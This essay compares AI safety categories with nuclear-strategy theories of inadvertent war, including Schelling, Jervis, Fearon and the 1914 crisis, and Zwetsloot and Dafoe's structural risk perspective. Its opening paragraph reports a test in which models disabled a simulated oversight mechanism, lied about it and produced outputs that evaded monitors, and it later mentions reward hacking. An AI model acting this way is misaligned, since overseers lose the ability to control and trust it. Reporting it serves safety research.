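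Some recent AI failures are hard to compare with a technical fault such as a short circuit, which does not work around safeguards. In a laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Penalizing such behaviour in training reduced it but could also lead to outputs that got past the monitors. Sandia's engineers had to assume that a determined person might get around a safety switch, and developers now have a similar reason to limit a model's access and permissions as well as correct its errors.

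### Testing the categories on real cases

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the five problems and looked for real cases of each.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal crashes of cars whose makers were collecting data on public roads, one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and the other a Tesla in Florida in 2016. The Tesla's software failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. On the 2016 account this looks like a failure of learning. The car also had a working override, the safeguard that researchers usually ask for, but the driver did not take over. Federal investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the automation, and that Tesla's method of monitoring his hands on the wheel had not kept him engaged.

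Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They use it to argue that a designer's intentions are a poor standard when the company gains and other people bear the harm. The point is good, but the example fits badly because the harm came from exposing data, not from anything the recommendation system did, and Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy as a separate problem.

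Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. Raji and Dobbe describe a new cancer drug that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases would not have changed Watson's recommendations. The paper presents the closure of the Houston programme as a result of such failings. The drug can't have been the reason, because the paper dates it to 2018 and cites a 2017 article for the closure. The weakness of the substitute data is a better explanation.

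Raji and Dobbe criticize the 2016 scheme for giving too little attention to mistakes in building, integrating and maintaining systems, for lacking support from real cases, and for neglecting everyone except the designer. The first criticism needs a small qualification, since Amodei and colleagues did mention implementation errors in their definition, though none of their five problems is about them. Raji and Dobbe also chose their four cases to fit the problems, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. The two crashes are still strong evidence that a list of design problems can miss what investigators regard as the main cause.

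### A bibliography without strategists

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites no works on nuclear weapons or strategy, though it would be a likely place to find a link if the idea of an AI accident had descended from the 1950s idea of accidental war. Its 170 references are to works on machine learning, statistics, economics and engineering, with some by writers on the long-term future of AI. The closest to strategy is an open letter against autonomous weapons, which the paper cites on military concerns and abuse. The only echo of Kahn is the phrase "thinking the unthinkable" in the title of a 1979 article by the statistician Bradley Efron about computers and statistical theory.

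Missing citations are weak evidence by themselves, because people absorb ideas without remembering where they met them. But Amodei and colleagues also described groups doing related work, including engineers who had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system and institutes in Oxford and Berkeley that studied superintelligence. They wrote that systems can depart from their designers' purpose in almost any engineering discipline. This agrees with what Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported about where such researchers look for lessons.

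So the category probably came from engineering. It resembles Sandia's list because weapons designers are engineers too, and they had to ask how a machine might do something its makers did not intend.

### Faulty weapon or unwanted war

Whatever its origins, an AI accident as defined in 2016 is fairly clearly more like a weapon fault than an unwanted war. The definition requires one designer, one system and a gap between what the designer wanted and what the system does. A bomb that explodes in a fire meets all three conditions, whereas an unwanted war needs at least two governments, each reacting to what it expects of the other. A single robot in an otherwise empty office could run into most of the five problems, and the remedy would be to design or train it better. Distributional shift also closely resembles Sandia's second hazard, equipment that fails in surroundings its designers did not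 foresee.

There is also a serious case for the other answer. A robot that hacks its reward has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it is maximizing the score it was given. Amodei and colleagues say that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The robot is rather like Kahn's governments, which calculate correctly and end up in a war that neither wanted.

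Safety science, the study of disasters in complex technical organizations, also supports this case. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) Drawing on the work of Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson, they look for causes in incentives, communication and management. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The system worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing had not told pilots about key differences. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for the neglect of safety work before the fatal crashes. If most AI accidents have causes like these, the short circuit is the wrong model for them.

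But weapons engineers also counted faults that involved no broken parts. Sandia's sneak circuits were combinations of working components, and the engineers classed them as malfunctions of the weapon. A badly chosen reward is likewise a design fault, and its designer can correct it without anyone else's agreement, whereas a government cannot redesign its rival. Kroll and colleagues give good reasons to look beyond the machine for the causes of an accident, but a company that cuts corners under commercial pressure is in a different situation from two states that each fear the other will strike first.

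The unwanted war is a better match for some failures among several AI agents. Bengio and colleagues give the example of agents that fail to manage a shared resource because what benefits each one conflicts with what benefits the group. Each agent may do what its designer intended, and making one agent more restrained may only leave more for the others to take.

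## Inadvertent war and the structural causes of conflict

An inadvertent war is harder to explain than a technical fault, because both governments preferred peace and could have kept it by holding back. Strategists and political scientists have tried to explain such wars by mutual fear, the lack of any authority above states, weapons technology and unenforceable promises. They have applied most of these explanations to the outbreak of the First World War.

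### Schelling's burglar

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". He wrote the paper for RAND and later made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may expect the householder to shoot, and so shoot first, or he may think the householder expects him to shoot. A small fear on each side could seemingly grow, through "he thinks I think he thinks", until somebody fires. Schelling wanted to know whether calculation alone could produce this growth.

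In his model, each of two players either attacks or holds back. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. As long as *h* is below 1, neither has a reason to attack a peaceful opponent. But each player also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leader is irrational or somebody launches an attack by mistake. Both players know both probabilities.

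Consider a player whose opponent has such a probability *P*. Holding back brings peace with probability 1 − *P* and a surprise attack with probability *P*, so it is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Attacking brings *h* if the opponent was holding back and nothing if the opponent attacked too, so it is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, or *h* − *Ph*. The term *Ph* cancels, and holding back is better as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*.

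The player's own chance of attacking by mistake changes the values but not this condition. In Schelling's main illustration *h* is 0.5, so peace is stable while *P* is below 50 per cent for both players. If both have a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4. If one player's chance is instead 80 per cent, the other has to attack in self-defence. The first player would otherwise have chosen to hold back, but foresees this and attacks as well.

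The fears do not multiply, however. Either one player's *P* is high enough to make both attack at once, or the risk does not change. If the householder and the burglar can both see that neither is quite frightened enough to shoot, neither has more to fear than at the start.

An invented example, simpler than Schelling's, makes the effect of weapons easier to see. Suppose a state values peace at 1, suffering the first blow at 0, and striking first at *w*. If it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting has an expected value of 1 − *p*, so it prefers to strike when *w* exceeds 1 − *p*. When *w* is 0.3, the state strikes only if it thinks an attack more than 70 per cent likely. New missiles that can destroy most of the enemy's bombers on the ground might raise *w* to 0.9. The state would then strike if it thought an attack more than 10 per cent likely, although its motives have not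 changed and it still prefers peace to the most successful attack.

A player can therefore gain by being worse at surprise attacks. In one of Schelling's cases, the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, which is above the limit, and both sides attack. If the threatened player can't surprise anyone, it gains nothing by going first. The opponent knows this, so both hold back. Schelling compared the players to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

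When two armed people might shoot from nervousness rather than calculation, each one's fear increases the other's, because each can see the other's hand shaking. Schelling found a rational counterpart to this nervousness in warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. On a given budget, a state can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

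Whether this process stops depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose each answers a rise of one percentage point in the other's risk of a mistaken attack with a rise of half a point in its own. An initial increase of one point then grows to 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.33 points, and stops. If each side reacts more than one for one, the risk keeps growing. Schelling showed that two similar players might both be safer with no warning systems than with the systems they would choose separately. But an agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because much depends on how long a government will wait to be sure, which inspectors cannot observe. He thought it more practical for each side to help improve the other's system, or for both to build forces that could not achieve surprise.

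The model's weak point is its assumption that the players know each other's payoffs and chances of attacking irrationally. Governments in a crisis usually have to guess at both. The model also assumes that the players cannot make a binding agreement not to attack. This is a reasonable assumption about states, but it needs explaining, and the explanation became a separate subject of study.

### Waltz's three levels

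In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war by where earlier thinkers had found the main cause. Some found it in human greed, pride or foolishness. Others found it inside states, with Lenin blaming capitalism and liberals blaming despots. A third group found it in the relations among states, which have no government over them. Waltz called these three explanations "images". Each has its own remedy: better people, better states, or some change in the international system.

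Waltz illustrated the third level with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hungry hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but a hare runs past that any one of them could catch alone. Jervis (1978) ranks the outcomes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Each hunter would most like to share the stag, then to catch a hare while the others wait, then for everyone to chase hares, and least of all to wait at his post while somebody else runs off. The hunters may fail to get the stag even though it is everyone's first choice, because a hunter who suspects that another is unreliable has reason to go after the hare. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the rest a reason too.

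Waltz called anarchy a permissive cause of war, meaning that wars can happen because nothing exists to prevent them. Particular wars result from the acts of particular people and states. Anarchy was as complete in the peaceful years before 1914 as in the summer of that year, so it cannot explain why war broke out when it did.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz defined the structure of the international system as anarchy, which is constant, and the distribution of power, which varies, above all in the number of great powers. He thought two great powers were safer than several, partly because several have to rely on allies. In 1914, Germany would have stood alone between France and Russia if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, so the weaker ally could pull the stronger one into a war. This account explains more than anarchy alone, but it does not explain why the same alliances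 had come through earlier crises without war.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Jervis argues that anarchy not only permits wars but also makes it hard for states that are content with what they have to reach goals they share. One reason is that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a peaceful neighbour may turn hostile later. Another is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Householders can put bars on their windows without endangering others, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because Germany's fleet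 was aimed at Britain, but the Germans knew that their trade and colonies were at Britain's mercy.

A British army memorandum of 1903 on a possible railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, shows how officials reasoned about the dilemma. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only Britain built a railway, and Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would be no worse off apart from the wasted money, so on balance it was better to build. Jervis points out that the memorandum omitted the possibility that neither country would build.

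The severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, or how easy attacking is compared with defending, which Jervis divides into a question about money and a question about timing. If a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, an arms race is likely. If it can spend less, each side can answer the other with a smaller increase, and the race dies down. The question about timing is whether a state with given forces does better to strike or to wait, for which Jervis cites Schelling's chapter on surprise attack. Technology and geography affect the answers to both questions. Mountains and oceans, for example, slow an attacker.

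The other variable is whether states can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without frightening its neighbours and will have some warning when one of them prepares to attack. Many diplomats doubted that the two could be distinguished. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The two variables give four combinations, and Jervis describes a nuclear version of each.

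| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Nuclear version: vulnerable missiles and bombers aimed at one another | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure together. Nuclear version: well-protected missiles on land |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the enemy can hunt down | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the enemy cannot find |

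Ordinary defence against nuclear weapons is impossible, but a second-strike capability has much the same effect as a strong defence. It lets both sides be secure at once, and neither gains by striking first.

Jervis thinks most periods of history resemble the upper right-hand box. He puts Europe before 1914 close to the upper left, because its leaders believed that the attacker had a great advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, and Europe would have been in the lower right-hand box, the safest of the four, if its leaders had understood this. In the 1950s, leaders made the opposite mistake and did not notice that their nuclear forces were dangerously vulnerable. Jervis thinks the decade would have been even more dangerous if they had. In both cases governments acted on their beliefs about the balance between attack and defence, which makes the theory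 harder to test, because beliefs are harder to observe than physical defences.

The balance between offence and defence is also hard to judge. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts concluded that $20,000 anti-tank missiles had restored the defence's advantage over $500,000 tanks. Others doubted this on re-examination. Jervis, writing about five years after the war, could not say who was right, and a general in the middle of a crisis will seldom know more.

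### Posen and escalation inside a war

Kahn had found it hard to give a plausible reason why a limited war would become nuclear. The American political scientist Barry Posen supplied a reason in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which examined what would happen to nuclear forces during a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) lists Posen's paper among the applications of offence-defence theory.

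His main case was the sea north of Norway. To protect convoys across the Atlantic, the American navy planned to sink Soviet attack submarines near their bases. The Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in the same waters. Even without orders to hunt the missile submarines, American captains would probably sink some, destroying part of the Soviet retaliatory force. Soviet leaders might be unable to tell whether this was a side effect of the fighting or preparation for a nuclear attack. As in Schelling's model, they would then have a motive to fire before they lost the ability to do so.

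This differs from an accident because the American captains would be carrying out their orders correctly, and from deliberate escalation because no government would have decided to threaten the other's nuclear deterrent. Posen blamed the security dilemma, military organizations' preference for offensive plans, and the confusion of war, which would leave leaders on both sides poorly informed about what their own forces were doing. Jervis had already noticed part of the problem, and he thought it would be difficult but not impossible to design an anti-submarine force that could protect shipping without endangering Soviet missile submarines. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought, so the case remains an untested forecast.

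### Fearon and Powell on promises

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), objected that anarchy and fear do not explain why states fight instead of settling. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The first can expect 0.5 from war and the second 0.3, so any division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires showing why they fail to agree on one of these divisions.

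Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight instead of settling. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and they cannot simply share it because each has an incentive to bluff. Second, states may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Schelling's gunmen have this second problem. Each would gladly promise not to shoot, but if shooting first is valuable enough, neither can believe the other's promise. Fearon also considered a third reason, that some disputed things cannot be divided, but thought it less convincing.

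Promises are also a problem when power is shifting. In another invented example, a territory yields 1 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. A declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7 but next year with probability only 0.1, and a war in either year reduces each side's total by 0.1. If they fight now, the declining state expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 and the rising state 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would do better by dividing the territory 0.7 to 0.3 in each year, which gives them 1.4 and 0.6.

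But next year the rising state could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war. Whatever it says now, it will not settle for 0.3 then, and it will leave the declining state at most 0.2. Even if the rising state gives up the whole territory this year, the declining state can count on no more than 1.2 in all, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting, so it attacks. If the declining state's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.5, the rising state could have left it as much as 0.6 next year, and they could have made a deal.

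Robert Powell generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information, because the rising state cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. The other state may then start a preventive war to avoid a harder fight later. Schelling's model describes pre-emption, in which both sides hurry to attack because moving first gives an advantage. Better-protected forces remove most of the reason to pre-empt, but they may do little to reassure a state that expects its rival to overtake it.

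### War by timetable

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German support, declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia, which backed Serbia, had begun secret preparations on 25 and 26 July. It mobilized against Austria-Hungary on the 29th and ordered general mobilization on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. The German army's march through Belgium brought Britain into the war.

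The historian A. J. P. Taylor put much of the blame for the First World War on the railways. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he argued that the general staffs had planned mobilization years in advance, down to the movement of individual trains, and could not improvise without causing widespread confusion. Rulers who wanted to mobilize only as a gesture had to choose between mobilizing fully and hardly at all. For Germany, full mobilization also meant war, because the Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France before Russia was ready. This required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a railway junction. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the railways to illustrate a structural cause of conflict, adding that scholars still debate the point.

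Van Evera also thinks that inflexible plans helped to spread the war, but he counts railways, along with barbed wire and the machine gun, among the inventions that helped defenders. Soldiers and politicians believed they favoured attackers, a belief he calls the cult of the offensive. The French commander Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that faster guns helped the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of a thousand bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage is ten thousand. Foch's arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and his proof ignores the protection that trenches give defenders.

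Such beliefs made small delays seem fatal. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, warned Austria-Hungary that every hour of delay made things worse. Many officials also thought that mobilization could stay secret for a time. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to mobilize without Germany noticing at once, but the German ambassador caused consternation at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters announcing the call-up.

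Van Evera calculates that a government could have gained about two to four days at most by moving first, because the powers usually detected each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to respond. Leaders said they feared a delay of roughly that length. He concludes that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", a much weaker claim than that the timetables forced it. He also admits that he has to infer the leaders' motives from scattered testimony, and some of it conflicts with his conclusion. For example, Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one stage that Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia.

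### Trachtenberg's reply

In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts the older account's claim that Russia's general mobilization cut short negotiations that might well have succeeded. But he doubts that military schedules left politicians unable to prevent war.

The first is that the politicians understood the risks they were taking. Russian leaders tried to hide their early preparations because they knew these might provoke Germany. There was also not much of a peace process for the timetables to interrupt. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention any government gave to the terms of a settlement, such as how Austria-Hungary might get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty.

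Trachtenberg's other reason is that the danger of war produced most of the diplomacy. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, he changed course, and at three in the morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Two days later Grey offered to stand aside from France and Russia if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. Mobilization pushed the governments towards a bargain but left them too little time to make one, and Trachtenberg thinks either effect could have proved stronger. He regrets that Russia mobilized too quickly, that Britain's diplomacy was too slow, and that Germany pressed for a settlement only at the very end.

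This argument is strong against the claim that timetables made the war unavoidable, but weaker against the claim that they made it more likely. If the armies had needed three more weeks to mobilize, Bethmann Hollweg's telegram and Grey's offer would have had time to work, and Trachtenberg himself describes both as coming too late.

Earlier crises support the same conclusion. In *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians published by Cambridge University Press, the moderator observed that recent writers call the war improbable and that the powers had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. They had railways and mobilization plans in those crises too. According to Van Evera, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized in Galicia, near the Russian border, during the 1912 crisis, and Russian intelligence missed it. No war followed, but the Russian command was horrified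 when it found out and resolved not to let this happen again, so the crisis probably made the next one more dangerous.

### Fear of 1917

The theory of shifting power fits the German evidence better than the timetable explanation does. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent, and German leaders expected it to be much stronger by 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote in July 1914 that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been a preventive one "in a certain sense". Van Evera reports that the Kaiser took Russia's new railway lines for preparations for a great war in 1916 and wondered whether it might be better to attack than to wait.

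Van Evera argues that such fears also depended on the cult of the offensive, since a larger Russian army is much less alarming if defenders nearly always win. In newer research cited by Trachtenberg, the historian Stig Förster reports that Moltke had predicted as early as 1905 that a war with France would be long and exhausting, and that some German general staff studies found that the army could not surround and destroy the French as Schlieffen had intended. If the generals did not believe in an easy victory, the cult of the offensive explains less than Van Evera thought, though it may still explain part of their motive. A general who expects a hard war now and a hopeless one in three years has a reason to fight now, but he would expect the later war to be hopeless only if he thought Russia could attack successfully.

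In *1914 Revisited* (1986), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued instead that the offensive plans came largely from alliances. France needed Russia to attack Germany early, and a Russian army that stayed behind its fortifications would not have helped France. Jervis had already made the general point that states with allies to protect may need offensive forces even if they want no territory. On this view, leaders could have planned to attack even if they fully understood the power of the defence.

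Whether 1914 was an inadvertent war depends on what the governments wanted. Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking on both sides. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion. On 6 August President Raymond Poincaré noted that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation. Poincaré's note is weaker evidence than it looks, because German troops were already in Belgium by then, and a leader may reject a truce in a war he would not have started.

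Dale Copeland, replying in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, argues that the parallel is false. Germany preferred a continental war to a local victory over Serbia, because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. France and Russia would have preferred peace, and mobilized because they thought war was days away. Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power there. He also objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed.

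Schuker's last point matters more for blame than for explanation. In Fearon and Powell's argument, the rising state need not be hostile now; it only has to be unable to promise moderation later, and no Russian minister could have made that promise for 1917. Jervis, who introduced the forum, found Germany's fears not unreasonable, though he thought better policies might have dealt with them. But if Copeland is right about what Germany preferred, Germany attacked deliberately, out of fear, and Kahn would have classed the war as one of calculation. The theories of inadvertent war would then apply mainly to the other powers and to the speed of events in the last week.

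Part of the explanation also lies at Waltz's second level, the internal structure of states. Germany was rich enough to spend more on its armed forces than the roughly 3.5 per cent of national income it was spending on the eve of the war. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, argues that domestic politics kept it from doing so. If he is right, the decline that frightened German leaders came partly from their own constitution and tax system.

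### What the theorists mean by structure

These writers disagree about what a structural cause is. For Waltz in 1979, structure meant anarchy and the distribution of power. Technologies such as railways and machine guns were not part of the structure, though they could alter it by making one state much stronger than another. The shift in power towards Russia that German leaders feared was structural in this sense, but the mobilization timetables were not.

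Jervis starts from the same anarchy but uses technology and geography to explain why it is only sometimes deadly. Van Evera builds on Jervis by adding people's beliefs about technology, which moves the theory back towards Waltz's first two levels. Generals held a false belief about machine guns that their schools had taught them, and a better education might have corrected it without any change in anarchy, power or weapons.

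The choice of definition affects what anyone can do about the danger. States can hardly abolish anarchy and rarely agree to redistribute power, but they can sometimes change weapons and fortifications. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Jervis quotes a Japanese diplomat who described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The arrangement made both countries safer for about a decade, while each was willing to leave the other's possessions alone, but it did not survive Japan's decision to expand.

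## The structural perspective on AI risk, as its authors stated it

By 2018, people who studied AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and malicious use. In a Cambridge lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Avin (2018) presented this division as a table with separate rows for the near term and the long term. He made recommendations in three of the four boxes and put a sad face in the one for long-term malicious use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) took up dangers that the division left out, those that could arise even when nobody meant harm and the machines worked as intended.

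### Dangers without a category

Brundage and colleagues had named such dangers but excluded them from their report on malicious use. They set aside indirect threats, such as those that might follow from mass unemployment, and "system-level threats", which come from the interaction of actors who are not malicious. For example, competing groups might race to the bottom on AI safety, or conflicts might spiral out of control as autonomous weapons became faster. Brundage and colleagues called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and said they needed further study. Dafoe's article with Zwetsloot a year later reads like the beginning of that study.

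In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, a conference paper, Matthijs Maas (2018) of the law faculty in Copenhagen kept two categories, "(ab)use" and "accident", but broadened them. (Ab)use included the effects of many actors using AI as intended, often in competition with one another. Among these effects were unemployment and the loss of privacy, but also cheap swarms of autonomous weapons that could overwhelm defences and so give an advantage to whoever struck first. Maas added that better sensors might expose missile submarines that had been secure.

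To explain accidents, Maas drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the nuclear reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that some systems are bound to fail occasionally because their parts interact in hidden ways and have no slack between them. Maas thought many AI systems were like this. He also thought competition would add to the risk, since rivals would be tempted to deploy systems they had barely tested. His paper therefore already contains most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe later called structural, but divides it between two categories. It places AI's effect on the incentive to attack under use, and competition's effect on AI safety under accidents.

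In May of that year Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast interview about AI and world politics. Dafoe named four extreme risks that he thought could come from the AI of the day without further advances: mass unemployment and inequality, monopolies that push countries back towards protectionism, surveillance and robotic repression, and the loss of strategic stability. He also explained how a belief alone can start an arms race. A government that thinks its rival regards AI as strategic has to worry about what the rival will do, even if the government itself does not regard AI that way. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had made it while talking to students about their science projects, and the world's press covered it eagerly.

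Three months later, Dafoe (2018) listed four sources of catastrophe in his research agenda, *AI Governance*: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and the erosion of values by competition. He described them all as negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thanked both Maas and Zwetsloot for their help.

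The word "structural" appears prominently in Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, an undated set of slides published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization concerned with dangerous technologies. One slide, which credits the idea to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, sets eight "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse:

- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
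- a fast-moving problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
- dual use and broad availability
- highly technical subject matter
- competitive incentives

Earlier in the talk, Dafoe had shown the same list as "governance properties of AI". Only the last item is clearly about what rivals do to one another. Most of the others explain why a government would find AI hard to regulate even if it had no rivals. The slides are undated, so they may be a draft of the 2019 argument or a summary of it, but they show that Dafoe's idea of structure included much more than the causes of war.

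### The slope and the avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin their 2019 article by arguing that the misuse and accident perspectives tend to focus on the last step before the harm, which is the person who abused the system or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. In their view, the chain of causes often goes back much further and offers more places to intervene. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This criticism is a little unfair to the earlier work, because Brundage and colleagues, Dafoe among them, had already proposed intervening much earlier, by reviewing dangerous research before publication.

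Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued that a technology can do harm by changing people's incentives, even if it works properly and nobody abuses it. Their historical example was the railways of 1914. They suggested questions to ask about any new technology. Does it make defensive acts look like offensive ones? Will it spread easily to others who might use it for harm? Does it increase uncertainty? Does it set private gain against public harm, or safety against performance? Does it make a competition look as if the winner will take everything?

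AI raises several of these questions outside nuclear strategy. Many analysts worry that it will help attackers more than defenders in cyberspace, which would add to the pressure states already feel to break into one another's networks in advance. In the economy, AI could do harm without anyone misusing it. It may lower the cost of replacing workers with machines, make personal data easier to collect and sell, and favour big companies if returns grow with scale.

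Existing incentives, in turn, affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former American deputy secretary of defence. He knew that autonomous weapons might cause accidents, but he thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". This competitive pressure would remain even if engineers were more careful.

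Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by whether changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the risk. The accident and misuse perspectives look for such an agent, for example a careless engineer or a malicious user. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing any one agent would leave the risk much the same. That assumption needs testing on real cases.

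If that is right, the remedy has to be collective. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives at once, though regulators usually lack money and skill. No such authority exists between countries, so states would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines. They would also need technical means to monitor one another and political means to punish cheating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave two examples of success, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences and so helped each superpower trust that its retaliation would get through. They said that such agreements had worked "at least for a while". The qualification is sensible, since the United States left the missile treaty in 2002.

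The argument is loosest where it moves from structural causes to collective remedies, because one party can sometimes reduce the danger alone. In Schelling's example, one business partner could make both men safer by buying the other a padlock, and a state can sometimes make both sides safer by protecting its own missiles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow for this when they write that coordinated change is "often the most, and sometimes the only" effective course.

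They were also not quite consistent about what structure is. For most of the article they treated it as a perspective to apply to accidents, misuse and other harms, but near the end they wrote of "structural risks", as if these were a third category. Their two main examples support different readings. A nuclear crisis that AI made more likely would be neither an accident nor misuse in the usual sense, which suggests a third category, but a fatal car crash is an accident that the structural perspective is supposed to explain better.

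### Submarines and mobile missiles

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing incentives concerns second-strike forces. Nuclear weapons are safest when an enemy cannot find them, and AI could help some states find them by making it easier to collect and analyse large amounts of data. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe mentioned satellite images, undersea sensors, submersibles that track submarines, and analysis of behaviour on social networks. Together these might reveal most missile submarines and mobile missiles, which he considered the two most secure parts of a nuclear arsenal. Hypersonic missiles would increase the danger by leaving leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

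A government that feared for its forces would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Schelling described this fear of surprise attack, but here AI is a new cause of it. AI would have made war more likely even if the war involved no AI weapons.

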